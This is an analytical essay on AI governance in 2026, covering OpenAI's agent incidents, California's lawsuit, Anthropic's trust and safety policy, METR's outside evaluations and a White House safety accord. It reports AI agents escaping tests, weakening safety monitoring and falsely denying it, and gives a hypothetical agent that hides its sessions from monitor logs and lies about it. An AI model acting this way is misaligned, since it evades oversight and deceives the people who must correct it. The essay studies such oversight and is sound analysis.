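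Altman said on the day of the Times article that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Three weeks later OpenAI disclosed two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. These incidents were much smaller than the attack on Hugging Face, but they affected the safeguard that OpenAI's recovery plan most depends on. By 18 November OpenAI was monitoring its models in most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

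### California goes to court

State officials had meanwhile begun to use their own powers. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and others asked the company to preserve its documents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and then sued on 16 November, as ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reported. He had approved OpenAI's restructuring and its safety committee a year earlier.

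California Attorney General Bonta argues in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies, and misled the public about how strictly it controlled its tests. Much of this overlaps with what OpenAI admitted in August. However, OpenAI maintains that it made mistakes in an unprecedented situation, while Bonta argues that its culture put growth ahead of safety and made such an incident predictable.

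The complaint also includes a new figure from Bonta, who says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure could include many trivial cases and a few serious ones, and he says OpenAI would not give him details of all the cases. He complains that the company answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

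Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) highlighted the second claim, which treats unsafe AI testing much as the law treats a factory that endangers its neighbors. He could have sued under both laws even without the 2025 agreement. He is asking a court to impose penalties and order changes that neither he nor OpenAI's committee had achieved through the governance terms he negotiated.

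The OpenAI Foundation, the committee's parent, is one of the defendants. If the case goes forward, the state could ask the court to order the foundation to hand over the committee's minutes, which should show whether anyone told committee members about the agents before 20 July.

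## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the right to choose most of its directors to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with seats for five trustees who have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic was trying to avoid the conflict of interest at OpenAI, where the controlling foundation owns about a quarter of the company and so gets richer as it grows. The trustees elect directors, who supervise the executives, but the trustees do not approve models themselves.

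### One share that elects directors

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors have wide discretion in how they do this. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who expects the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

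In an ordinary public benefit corporation, shareholders elect the directors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains how Anthropic changed this by creating a class of shares, Class T, for the trustees alone. Class T stock pays nothing and carries no vote on general shareholder business, but it lets the trust elect and remove certain directors. The number of those directors grew in stages as time passed and Anthropic raised more money. In 2023 Anthropic expected the trust to be able to elect a majority of the board within four years.

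The trust has used much of this power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that as of 7 October 2026 the trust could fill four of the seven board seats. The trust had filled three, with Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan, and the fourth was empty. Common shareholders had elected chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, and preferred shareholders had elected Yasmin Razavi.

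The empty seat mattered because Anthropic's charter let the chief executive break ties. If the three trust-elected directors had voted to delay a model and the other three had voted to release it, Dario Amodei would have decided. The trust had the right to a majority and could have gained one by filling the seat.

### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's leaders chose the first trustees. According to Anthropic, those trustees and their successors have since elected new members to one-year terms, consulting the company when they choose. The terms are short, but reelection depends on fellow trustees rather than management. Kevin Frazier, the law professor who questioned whether Meta's board was a good model for AI, called the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). He thought the founders'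 role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

Turnover has weakened that objection. By October 2026 the only original trustee left was the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist.

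The fifth seat raises a more serious concern. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. GAO's auditing standards treat job negotiations with an organization under audit as a threat to independence. The ban on owning shares doesn't address this threat, because a trustee with no shares can still want a job. Cuéllar may have been a demanding trustee throughout his term, but the remaining trustees now know that the company hires trustees. Requiring trustees to wait a few years before working for Anthropic would remove most of the problem.

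None of the four trustees made a career in AI safety. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was one of the original trustees, joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, concluded that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The trustees can probably judge whether a director is honest and competent, but would have more trouble judging a disputed safety test without technical help.

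### What changed when the shares began trading

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with US securities regulators before the sale, sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
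| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

The largest change is Class F. The founders' company now decides who fills the three seats that the trust does not control, and it wins any general shareholder vote. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that selling more Class A stock does not reduce the 50.1%. If most of the remaining founders can't agree on how to vote, their votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders. The trust and the founders therefore normally choose the whole board without public investors.

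Because the trust controls most board seats, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and may skip some of the usual investor protections. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, found that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that handles board nominations and corporate governance. The trust elects the Class T directors itself, so she cannot block its choices, but her seat gives management a voice on a committee where listed companies normally want only independent directors. Once most of the founders have left and Class F is gone, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year, which will make a quick takeover of the board harder.

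The listing may also make the public purpose easier to enforce. Delaware law lets shareholders sue over the balancing duty only if they own at least 2% of the company, or shares worth $2 million if the company is listed and that is less. In May 2026, when Anthropic was valued at $965 billion, 2% was worth about $19 billion. At the closing price on 20 November, $2 million bought about 22,500 shares, which many pension funds could afford. But courts defer to directors who make an informed decision without a personal interest in it, and people whom Claude harms can't use this provision unless they or their allies own enough stock.

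Investors with few votes can still put pressure on the company. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google bought about $10 billion of stock in the offering and Broadcom about $1 billion. Both also supply Anthropic. Before the listing, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reported that an earlier financing agreement let Google tie funding to revenue targets. Google's stock purchase reduced the amount Anthropic could still request under its agreement with Google to $10 billion. If a delayed release made Anthropic miss a target, it could lose access to some of that money, even if the trustees supported the delay. Employees who own stock also have reason to care about the share price.

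### Who can overrule the trustees

From the start, Anthropic let stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic said in 2023 that this would take a very large majority and the required share would rise as the trust gained power. It called the trust an experiment and wanted a way to correct mistakes.

loops read the charter in force in early October 2026 and found no such override. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent. loops inferred that the override was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. Members of Meta's Oversight Board have also criticized this secrecy.

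Critics were right that outsiders could not assess the trust, because they could not see what majority was needed to remove its powers or who counted toward it. If the founders and a few large investors could remove those powers, the trustees would know that they kept them only as long as those people were content.

The prospectus disclosed more about the arrangement, and Mowshowitz read it as confirming part of the critics' case. In his view, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they vote together. Both groups would usually have money at stake in such a dispute. At OpenAI in 2023, by contrast, almost the entire staff had to threaten to quit before the directors who had fired Sam Altman gave way. However, Stokel-Walker reports that changing Anthropic's structure requires substantial agreement among several parties, so a chief executive could not do it quietly or alone.

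Anthropic says in the filing that it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if the Class T share passes to someone who does not share the company's mission, directors will still have to follow the provisions on its public purpose. Anthropic justifies giving its co-founders so many votes by saying they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

There is a reasonable argument for some kind of override, because trustees can also make bad decisions. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, it left the brand's social mission to an independent board. Several US states later sold nearly $1 billion of pension investments over the brand's decision to stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory. One critic told Fortune (2026) that the board's members could do what they wanted, whatever the damage to Unilever, and that Unilever couldn't easily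 remove them. Trustees who control an AI company could do far more damage.

However, the need for an override doesn't explain why Anthropic kept its terms private. A published threshold would protect the company from a reckless trust just as well, and it would show how much support management needed to remove a trust that was doing its job.

### Checks inside the company

A separate document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, establishes Anthropic's internal safety checks and sets out how the company tests and protects models as they become more dangerous. The version that took effect in October 2024 divided the work as follows.

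| Check | Who decides | Stake in the release |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model is safe enough to train further or release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Both have a large one |
| Changes to the policy | The board, after consulting the trust | Mixed: some directors are executives, others come from outside |
| Staff reports of breaches | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or a director if the complaint is about that officer | The officer has a large one; a director's varies |

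The Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out and interpreting the policy. Jared Kaplan succeeded Sam McCandlish in the post in October 2024. Both men are co-founders, and Kaplan was Anthropic's chief science officer, so he judged the safety of models that his own scientists had built. He is also one of the seven people behind the Class F share. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which reduces what they would earn from a launch but not the credit they would get for it.

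This is close to pure self-review. Kaplan probably understood the models better than any outsider could, and the policy made two named people responsible for each decision, but it gave neither of them a personal reason to want a delay.

The policy gave the board a limited role. After Amodei and Kaplan decided to go ahead, they had to show the board and the trust their decision and the evidence for it before acting. This gave the trustees a right to information that OpenAI's directors lacked when they heard about the India test by chance. But the right applied only after the executives had decided, and the policy didn't require the trustees' agreement.

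Staff could report possible breaches anonymously, and the policy called for protection from retaliation. But a complaint that the company had released a model too early would normally have gone to an officer who had approved the release. The policy sensibly let directors hear complaints about the officer himself. Letting staff complain to the trustees would be better still, because they are the only people in the structure who must have no financial stake.

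Since then the board has created a safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were Narasimhan and Liddell, whom the trust elected and who do not work for Anthropic. Its closest counterpart is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is less independent but has clearer power to stop a release. OpenAI's agreement with California explicitly allows that committee to halt a release. Frazier looked for a similar rule in Anthropic's prospectus and found no explicit mandate that executives defer to the board on such questions.

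### Three tests in 2026

The first test came in February, when Anthropic adopted a third version of its policy. The old version committed the company to pause training if it could not make a dangerous model safe enough, but the new one no longer commits Anthropic to do so alone. Kaplan defended the change in an interview with Time, arguing that stopping while competitors went ahead would not help anyone.

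That argument has some merit, since a careful company that drops out leaves the field to others. But the officer responsible for enforcing the policy was also explaining why it should bind the company less. The 2024 rules required the board to consult the trust before approving the new version. The trustees' advice then would be a better measure of their influence than anything in the prospectus. By October, Mowshowitz understood the filing to mean that Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

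The second test concerned the safety policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A company reaches it when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In its first amended prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had done so. The company based this on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published safety documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not think had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the announcement covers the direction of the company's research and the documentation covers a single model.

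Anthropic deserves credit for announcing this nine days before its shares began trading. But the announcement was less of a sacrifice than it looks. The outside evaluator METR had just estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which would have made a denial awkward. Investors may like to hear that research is accelerating. Securities law also gave Anthropic a strong reason to be candid, whether or not the trustees or the internal checks were working, because a company that hides an important fact from investors can face lawsuits.

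The third test is Anthropic's disclosures that Claude models had entered outside systems during testing. Trustees can do little during such an incident, because only staff can shut down a test and the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Afterwards, the useful questions are when the safety and risk committee heard about it, whether the committee or the executives decided that testing could resume, and what the trustees learned. OpenAI has never published the equivalent dates for its own committee.

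### What the trust has visibly done

The trust's known acts are appointments. It elected Narasimhan to the board in April, Anthropic announced Bernanke as a trustee in July, and Stubbs followed in October. These are real uses of power, and they matter more at Anthropic than they would at a company where the chief executive picks the directors. But Anthropic's leaders welcomed each choice, so the appointments don't show what the trustees would do if they disagreed with the founders.

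The trustees also advise executives on major decisions, and may have changed some of those decisions in private. Private advice can work well, as it did for a time at Axon, whose advisers resigned publicly when the company stopped listening. Anthropic's trustees also have a stronger power, which is to remove directors, but using it would start a crisis at a newly listed company and might lead the founders and employees to try to overrule them. Smaller steps would be easier, such as publishing a yearly account of the decisions they advised on and whether Anthropic followed their advice.

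## METR as an outside evaluator at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trustees both rely on company staff to tell them what is happening inside the company. In 2026 the two companies also let in people from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior. METR began as a project of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, which announced in 2023 that METR would become a separate organization. METR has also run pilot risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

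METR finished three pieces of work in the second half of 2026. In August, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) covered the break-in at Hugging Face. Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, supplied one of the three investigators. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that there was little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. In November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

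| | Hugging Face break-in | Misalignment risk | Speed of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Team | Three people, six days on site | Three people | About 2.5 full-time staff, 11 weeks |
| What the team could reach | About 1,300 records of agents' work, 1.2 million message-board entries, nine researchers | The internal version of one report | The internal report, other internal data, about 15 interviews |
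| The company's rights over the text | Redact any non-public information | Redact anything or block publication | Redact any non-public information |
| What the company removed | Some details | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most useful |

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A week later METR proposed a procedure for investigating such incidents. The Decoder reported that METR wanted companies to log misbehavior by their agents and have the worst cases studied in more depth, ideally by independent researchers. OpenAI agreed terms with METR the next day.

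METR and OpenAI settled on seven questions. Six resembled ones in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to what the agents did. The list left out three topics from the proposal: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how their training had produced the behavior. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

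The seven questions were therefore about the agents, not the people in charge of them. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. That included the responders' decision to let a test continue and the later decision to restart testing, but none of the questions was about either decision. The period excluded the warnings in May and the agents' last week inside OpenAI's network. METR explained in detail how about 1,200 agents had communicated and why about 700 of them joined the attack, but it had no mandate to ask why OpenAI's staff hadn't stopped them.

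Within these limits, METR's access improved as the work went on. The investigators expected to spend two days on site. For their first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps in this evidence, OpenAI invited the team back and gave it 1,196 transcripts from a much simpler search. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant message-board activity. Without that check, they would have had to trust OpenAI's own selection of the evidence.

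They still couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved in the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers no longer had access to that model either.

Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read in the time available, so the team used AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search and summarize them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, so it was partly reviewing its own conduct. METR found that its AI assistants often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and it could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. Three people had six days to catch any mistakes. METR said it was less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones. It judged from excerpts and summaries that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the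 answers.

OpenAI published its own report on the same day and said METR's findings had informed it. METR did not see that report in advance or check its claims. The public therefore has an outside account of what the agents did, but only OpenAI's account of who saw the warnings.

OpenAI later let outsiders test the system it uses to monitor its agents, a subject that the July agreement had excluded and the safeguard the company most depends on. A METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the system and found a number of new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. OpenAI had already promised better monitoring by then, so any improvement can't be credited entirely to METR.

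### Reading Anthropic's case for low risk

Anthropic writes regular reports on the risks from its models and has asked METR to review several of them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models up to 15 July, including one the company had not released. Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in the report from "very low" to "low". It supported the "low" estimate by arguing that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities or severe misalignment that nobody had noticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave.

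Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

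The conclusion that the risk was low is a weaker endorsement than it seems, because it depends mainly on the model's limited capability, and each new model is meant to be more capable than the last. If it depended mainly on Anthropic's safeguards, it might still hold for a better model.

This review had the most restrictive terms of the three. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic had the right to block publication but did not use it, and it redacted nothing. METR made some minor changes after hearing from Anthropic but kept all its conclusions.

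Even so, the public can't check one of the most important judgments in the review. Anthropic's internal report included examples that it left out of the public version, and these led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers can compare Anthropic's long public description of its monitoring with METR's lower opinion of it, but they can't tell whether the examples were minor slips that METR took too seriously or failures that would alarm most people. The statement that Anthropic made no redactions is accurate because it applies to METR's review, not to Anthropic's own report.

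METR's criticism has changed Anthropic's reports before. In February, Anthropic claimed that there was very little risk of catastrophe from models automating research. METR found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported that conclusion. It then published an updated review that took account of changes Anthropic planned to make, along with the original and a list of the differences. METR (2026) said it would update the review again if Anthropic's final wording materially affected its opinion. Few of the councils and boards that advise companies leave such a clear record of their advice and the company's response.

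### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced a much more open arrangement that gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people had company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explained that Anthropic had given up the right to veto their conclusions, but it kept the right to redact some sensitive findings.

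The study of AI research speed had started before the announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives its dates as 12 August to 29 October. METR examined benchmark results, the computing power used for training, the number of employees and how they used AI. It had its own reason to do the study, having listed tracking AI that improves itself among the projects it was raising money for.

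METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, where success is clearly defined, about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It was highly uncertain and said that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not surprise it. The estimate drew on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. That index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

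The result depends on whose models are included. With models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less specialized for benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR also guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the main conclusion to most, but not all, of the METR staff involved.

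Anthropic described its speed-up from AI differently in its public and private reports. According to Brinsa, the public report in August described a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

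The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but on its own it suggested a fairly clear no, while the private version described a close call. The number two mattered because it was part of the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Only someone who had read both versions could tell the public how much they differed.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), released with the November assessment, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold but did not attribute this to its current models, so it did not fully accept METR's reading. METR's reports and the coming share sale probably both influenced the announcement's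 timing.

Preparing records for METR also unexpectedly led Anthropic to find an incident it had missed. In July, the company had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three cases in which Claude models had entered outside systems during tests. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or greater severity. The discovery of the fourth case did not depend on METR reaching any conclusion.

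### What readers lose

METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions in November, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

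METR said that much of the redacted material had multiple plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were both very unsure about it. Redaction does more harm in such a case than when the evidence points clearly in one direction and most competent readers would reach the same conclusion. Another expert might well have come up with a different number, but the redactions prevent outside experts from trying.

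Meanwhile, readers are drawing very large conclusions from the summary. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators at OpenAI, judged in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. She also wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, made a similar calculation about AI that can fully take over its own improvement, but noted that the estimates could be wrong. Both may be right, but even Cotra, a METR employee, had no part in the Anthropic study and relied on the public report without seeing the unredacted text.

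OpenAI's redactions in August did less damage. OpenAI limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR had included more than a hundred in its private report to the company. METR paraphrased the rest and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some numbers and some background on how the main model was trained. METR said that, apart from the redactions it described in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The main loss came from the questions OpenAI left out of the agreement, which a redaction statement would not reveal.

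### When secrecy is justified

Anthropic says it keeps some safety information private because the information could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. In November it said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That reason has some force, because if METR's best evidence showed which uses of AI had made Anthropic's research faster, publishing it would have helped competitors do the same and worsened the problem METR was trying to measure.

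Evaluators can also leak what they learn. METR disclosed in August that earlier in the year attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believed no sensitive information was exposed. But an organization with deep access to several frontier developers is an obvious target, and each company has reason to limit the information that leaves its offices.

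A company can also cite confidentiality to hide something embarrassing. In the weeks before its shares went on sale, Anthropic decided what counted as confidential. METR can tell readers that the redactions mattered, which is a useful protection, but it can't show them whether each one was necessary.

The reasons also justify some redactions better than others. Anthropic can reasonably keep secret the methods it uses to speed up its research. An example of a monitoring failure could be sensitive while the weakness still exists, because it might show an attacker, or a future model trained on published text, what the monitors miss. Once Anthropic had fixed the weakness, hiding the example would be much harder to justify, and the company could have published the number and rough severity of such cases at any time. There was no good security reason for the public to read "not yet by a factor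 of 2" while an evaluator read that the true figure might be higher, and disclosing that uncertainty would not have helped a competitor build anything.

Another team with the same access could check METR's interpretation of the evidence without making that evidence public. Anthropic says it is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes, citing TechCrunch, reported that Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said an evaluator's expertise and tests that others can repeat matter as well as access. A second team would be most useful if it examined the same question as METR.

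### Payment and the next invitation

METR does not accept payment from companies for these assessments, but it does accept free use of their models. It estimated that it used about $400,000 worth in its six days at OpenAI. Anthropic also provided free use, which METR used mostly to analyze data. In August, METR said it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. It therefore doesn't need fees from the companies it examines, unlike the commercial review boards that approve medical studies.

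METR's need for access is harder to remove. It depended on OpenAI for transcripts, interviews and the speed limit on its AI assistants, which OpenAI raised tenfold between the first visit and the third. A company could end such an arrangement by not inviting METR again, without dismissing anyone or breaking a promise.

METR was unusually frank about this pressure in a footnote to the August report. It said that its work relied on strong relationships with companies, that it didn't want to discourage them from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents, and that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" while drafting, editing and redacting the report. It stood by its substantive conclusions. METR also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented. Emphasis matters because most people learn about a long technical report through the few findings at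 the top.

METR's earlier testing created a milder conflict. METR published a summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, before OpenAI released the model. Just over a month later, it was investigating an attack involving agents that ran on the model. An investigator in that position has some interest in not finding that its earlier tests missed something. The agreement with OpenAI did not include questions about those tests, and a team that had never tested the model would have been freer to raise the issue.

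None of this is good evidence that companies have captured METR. Its reviewers rejected Anthropic's reasoning in February, called the company's August case far from adequate, and disclosed the private estimate that Anthropic had rounded down. Such criticism, made while Anthropic was giving them more access, would be surprising if the two were trading praise for access. The evidence of METR's independence from OpenAI is thinner, because METR accepted questions that avoided the company's own decisions and then called the exercise an excellent precedent for outside investigations.

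METR has some protection because it works with several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that assessed the risk from AI agents inside the companies. If one of them withdrew after a harsh review, METR could carry on with the others, and people would notice which company had left. This protection is weaker if every company prefers gentle reviewers, as each has some reason to. METR can also speak without any company's invitation. Its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September about the Hugging Face incident and similar risks across the industry.

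## The White House accord of September 2026 and other designs for frontier developers

METR works inside OpenAI and Anthropic at their invitation. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six companies met President Trump and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to make outside checks a standard part of developing AI. Trump has ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

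Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently disclosed tests in which their models got into places they weren't supposed to reach. The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. According to Basu, Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

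### The four layers

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) prints most of the text. Each company promises to set up the following:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as it wants, during both training and deployment, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats. It also makes sure that its models don't break into technical systems in unintended ways.
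2. A checking team. The company empowers an internal team to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator. An independent party assesses whether the controls work.
4. A board committee. Independent directors receive reports from the staff who run the controls, the checking team and the outside auditor, and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

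This is roughly the three lines model with an outside auditor added. It would have helped with two of the problems at OpenAI. Monitoring has to start during training, whereas the joint safety board with Microsoft and the later committee of directors both had powers tied to releases. Directors would also hear directly from the auditors, instead of relying on the chief executive for information as OpenAI's directors did in 2023.

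However, the checking team and the outside auditor only have to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are meant to do. A company that chose to monitor only 1% of its agents' work could pass if it did so reliably. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, it asked the harder question of whether the company's evidence and safeguards supported its conclusions.

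### What the companies left open

The accord does not define independence for either auditors or directors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argued that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. She runs Schellman, which sells such assessments, and would benefit from stricter rules, but her point is correct. An auditor that had helped design a company's controls could still call itself independent. The term is especially hard to apply to directors at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace any of them.

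The companies also did not agree on what auditors may see. METR had very different access in each of its three 2026 assignments, and any of those levels of access could satisfy the accord. None of the four promises requires a company to publish anything, even the auditor's name, or gives anyone the power to stop a model's training or release. The board committee has to make sure the company fixes problems, which might mean delaying a launch, but it has only the powers the full board gives it.

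The September text also had no dates. Trump's AI task force set some when it met the companies on 3 December, with SpaceX now attending in place of xAI. The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026) lists the deadlines. By the end of the year, each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

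The order of these dates is a little awkward, because each company hires an auditor a month before it must have the standards the auditor will apply. The auditor could spend that month commenting on the drafts, which would probably improve them, but it would then be checking rules it had helped to write. The companies also agreed in September to meet regularly and develop shared standards, so they will write much of what they are audited against.

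The December announcement also made it less clear who monitors safety and who checks that monitoring. According to Reuters' *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026), the companies agreed to form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". In the September text, the staff who run the controls did the monitoring, and the team and the auditor checked it. If the White House means the new wording literally, only the directors are left to check the monitors.

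### One incident, followed through the layers

To see how the layers might work, suppose an engineer asks an AI agent to reduce the load on an overworked logging service. The agent does this partly by leaving its own sessions out of the logs that the company's safety monitor reads. When the engineer asks whether the change affected monitoring, the agent says it did not. OpenAI disclosed two incidents of roughly this kind in October.

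| Layer | Who learns of it | Who can act | Who might suppress it |
|---|---|---|---|
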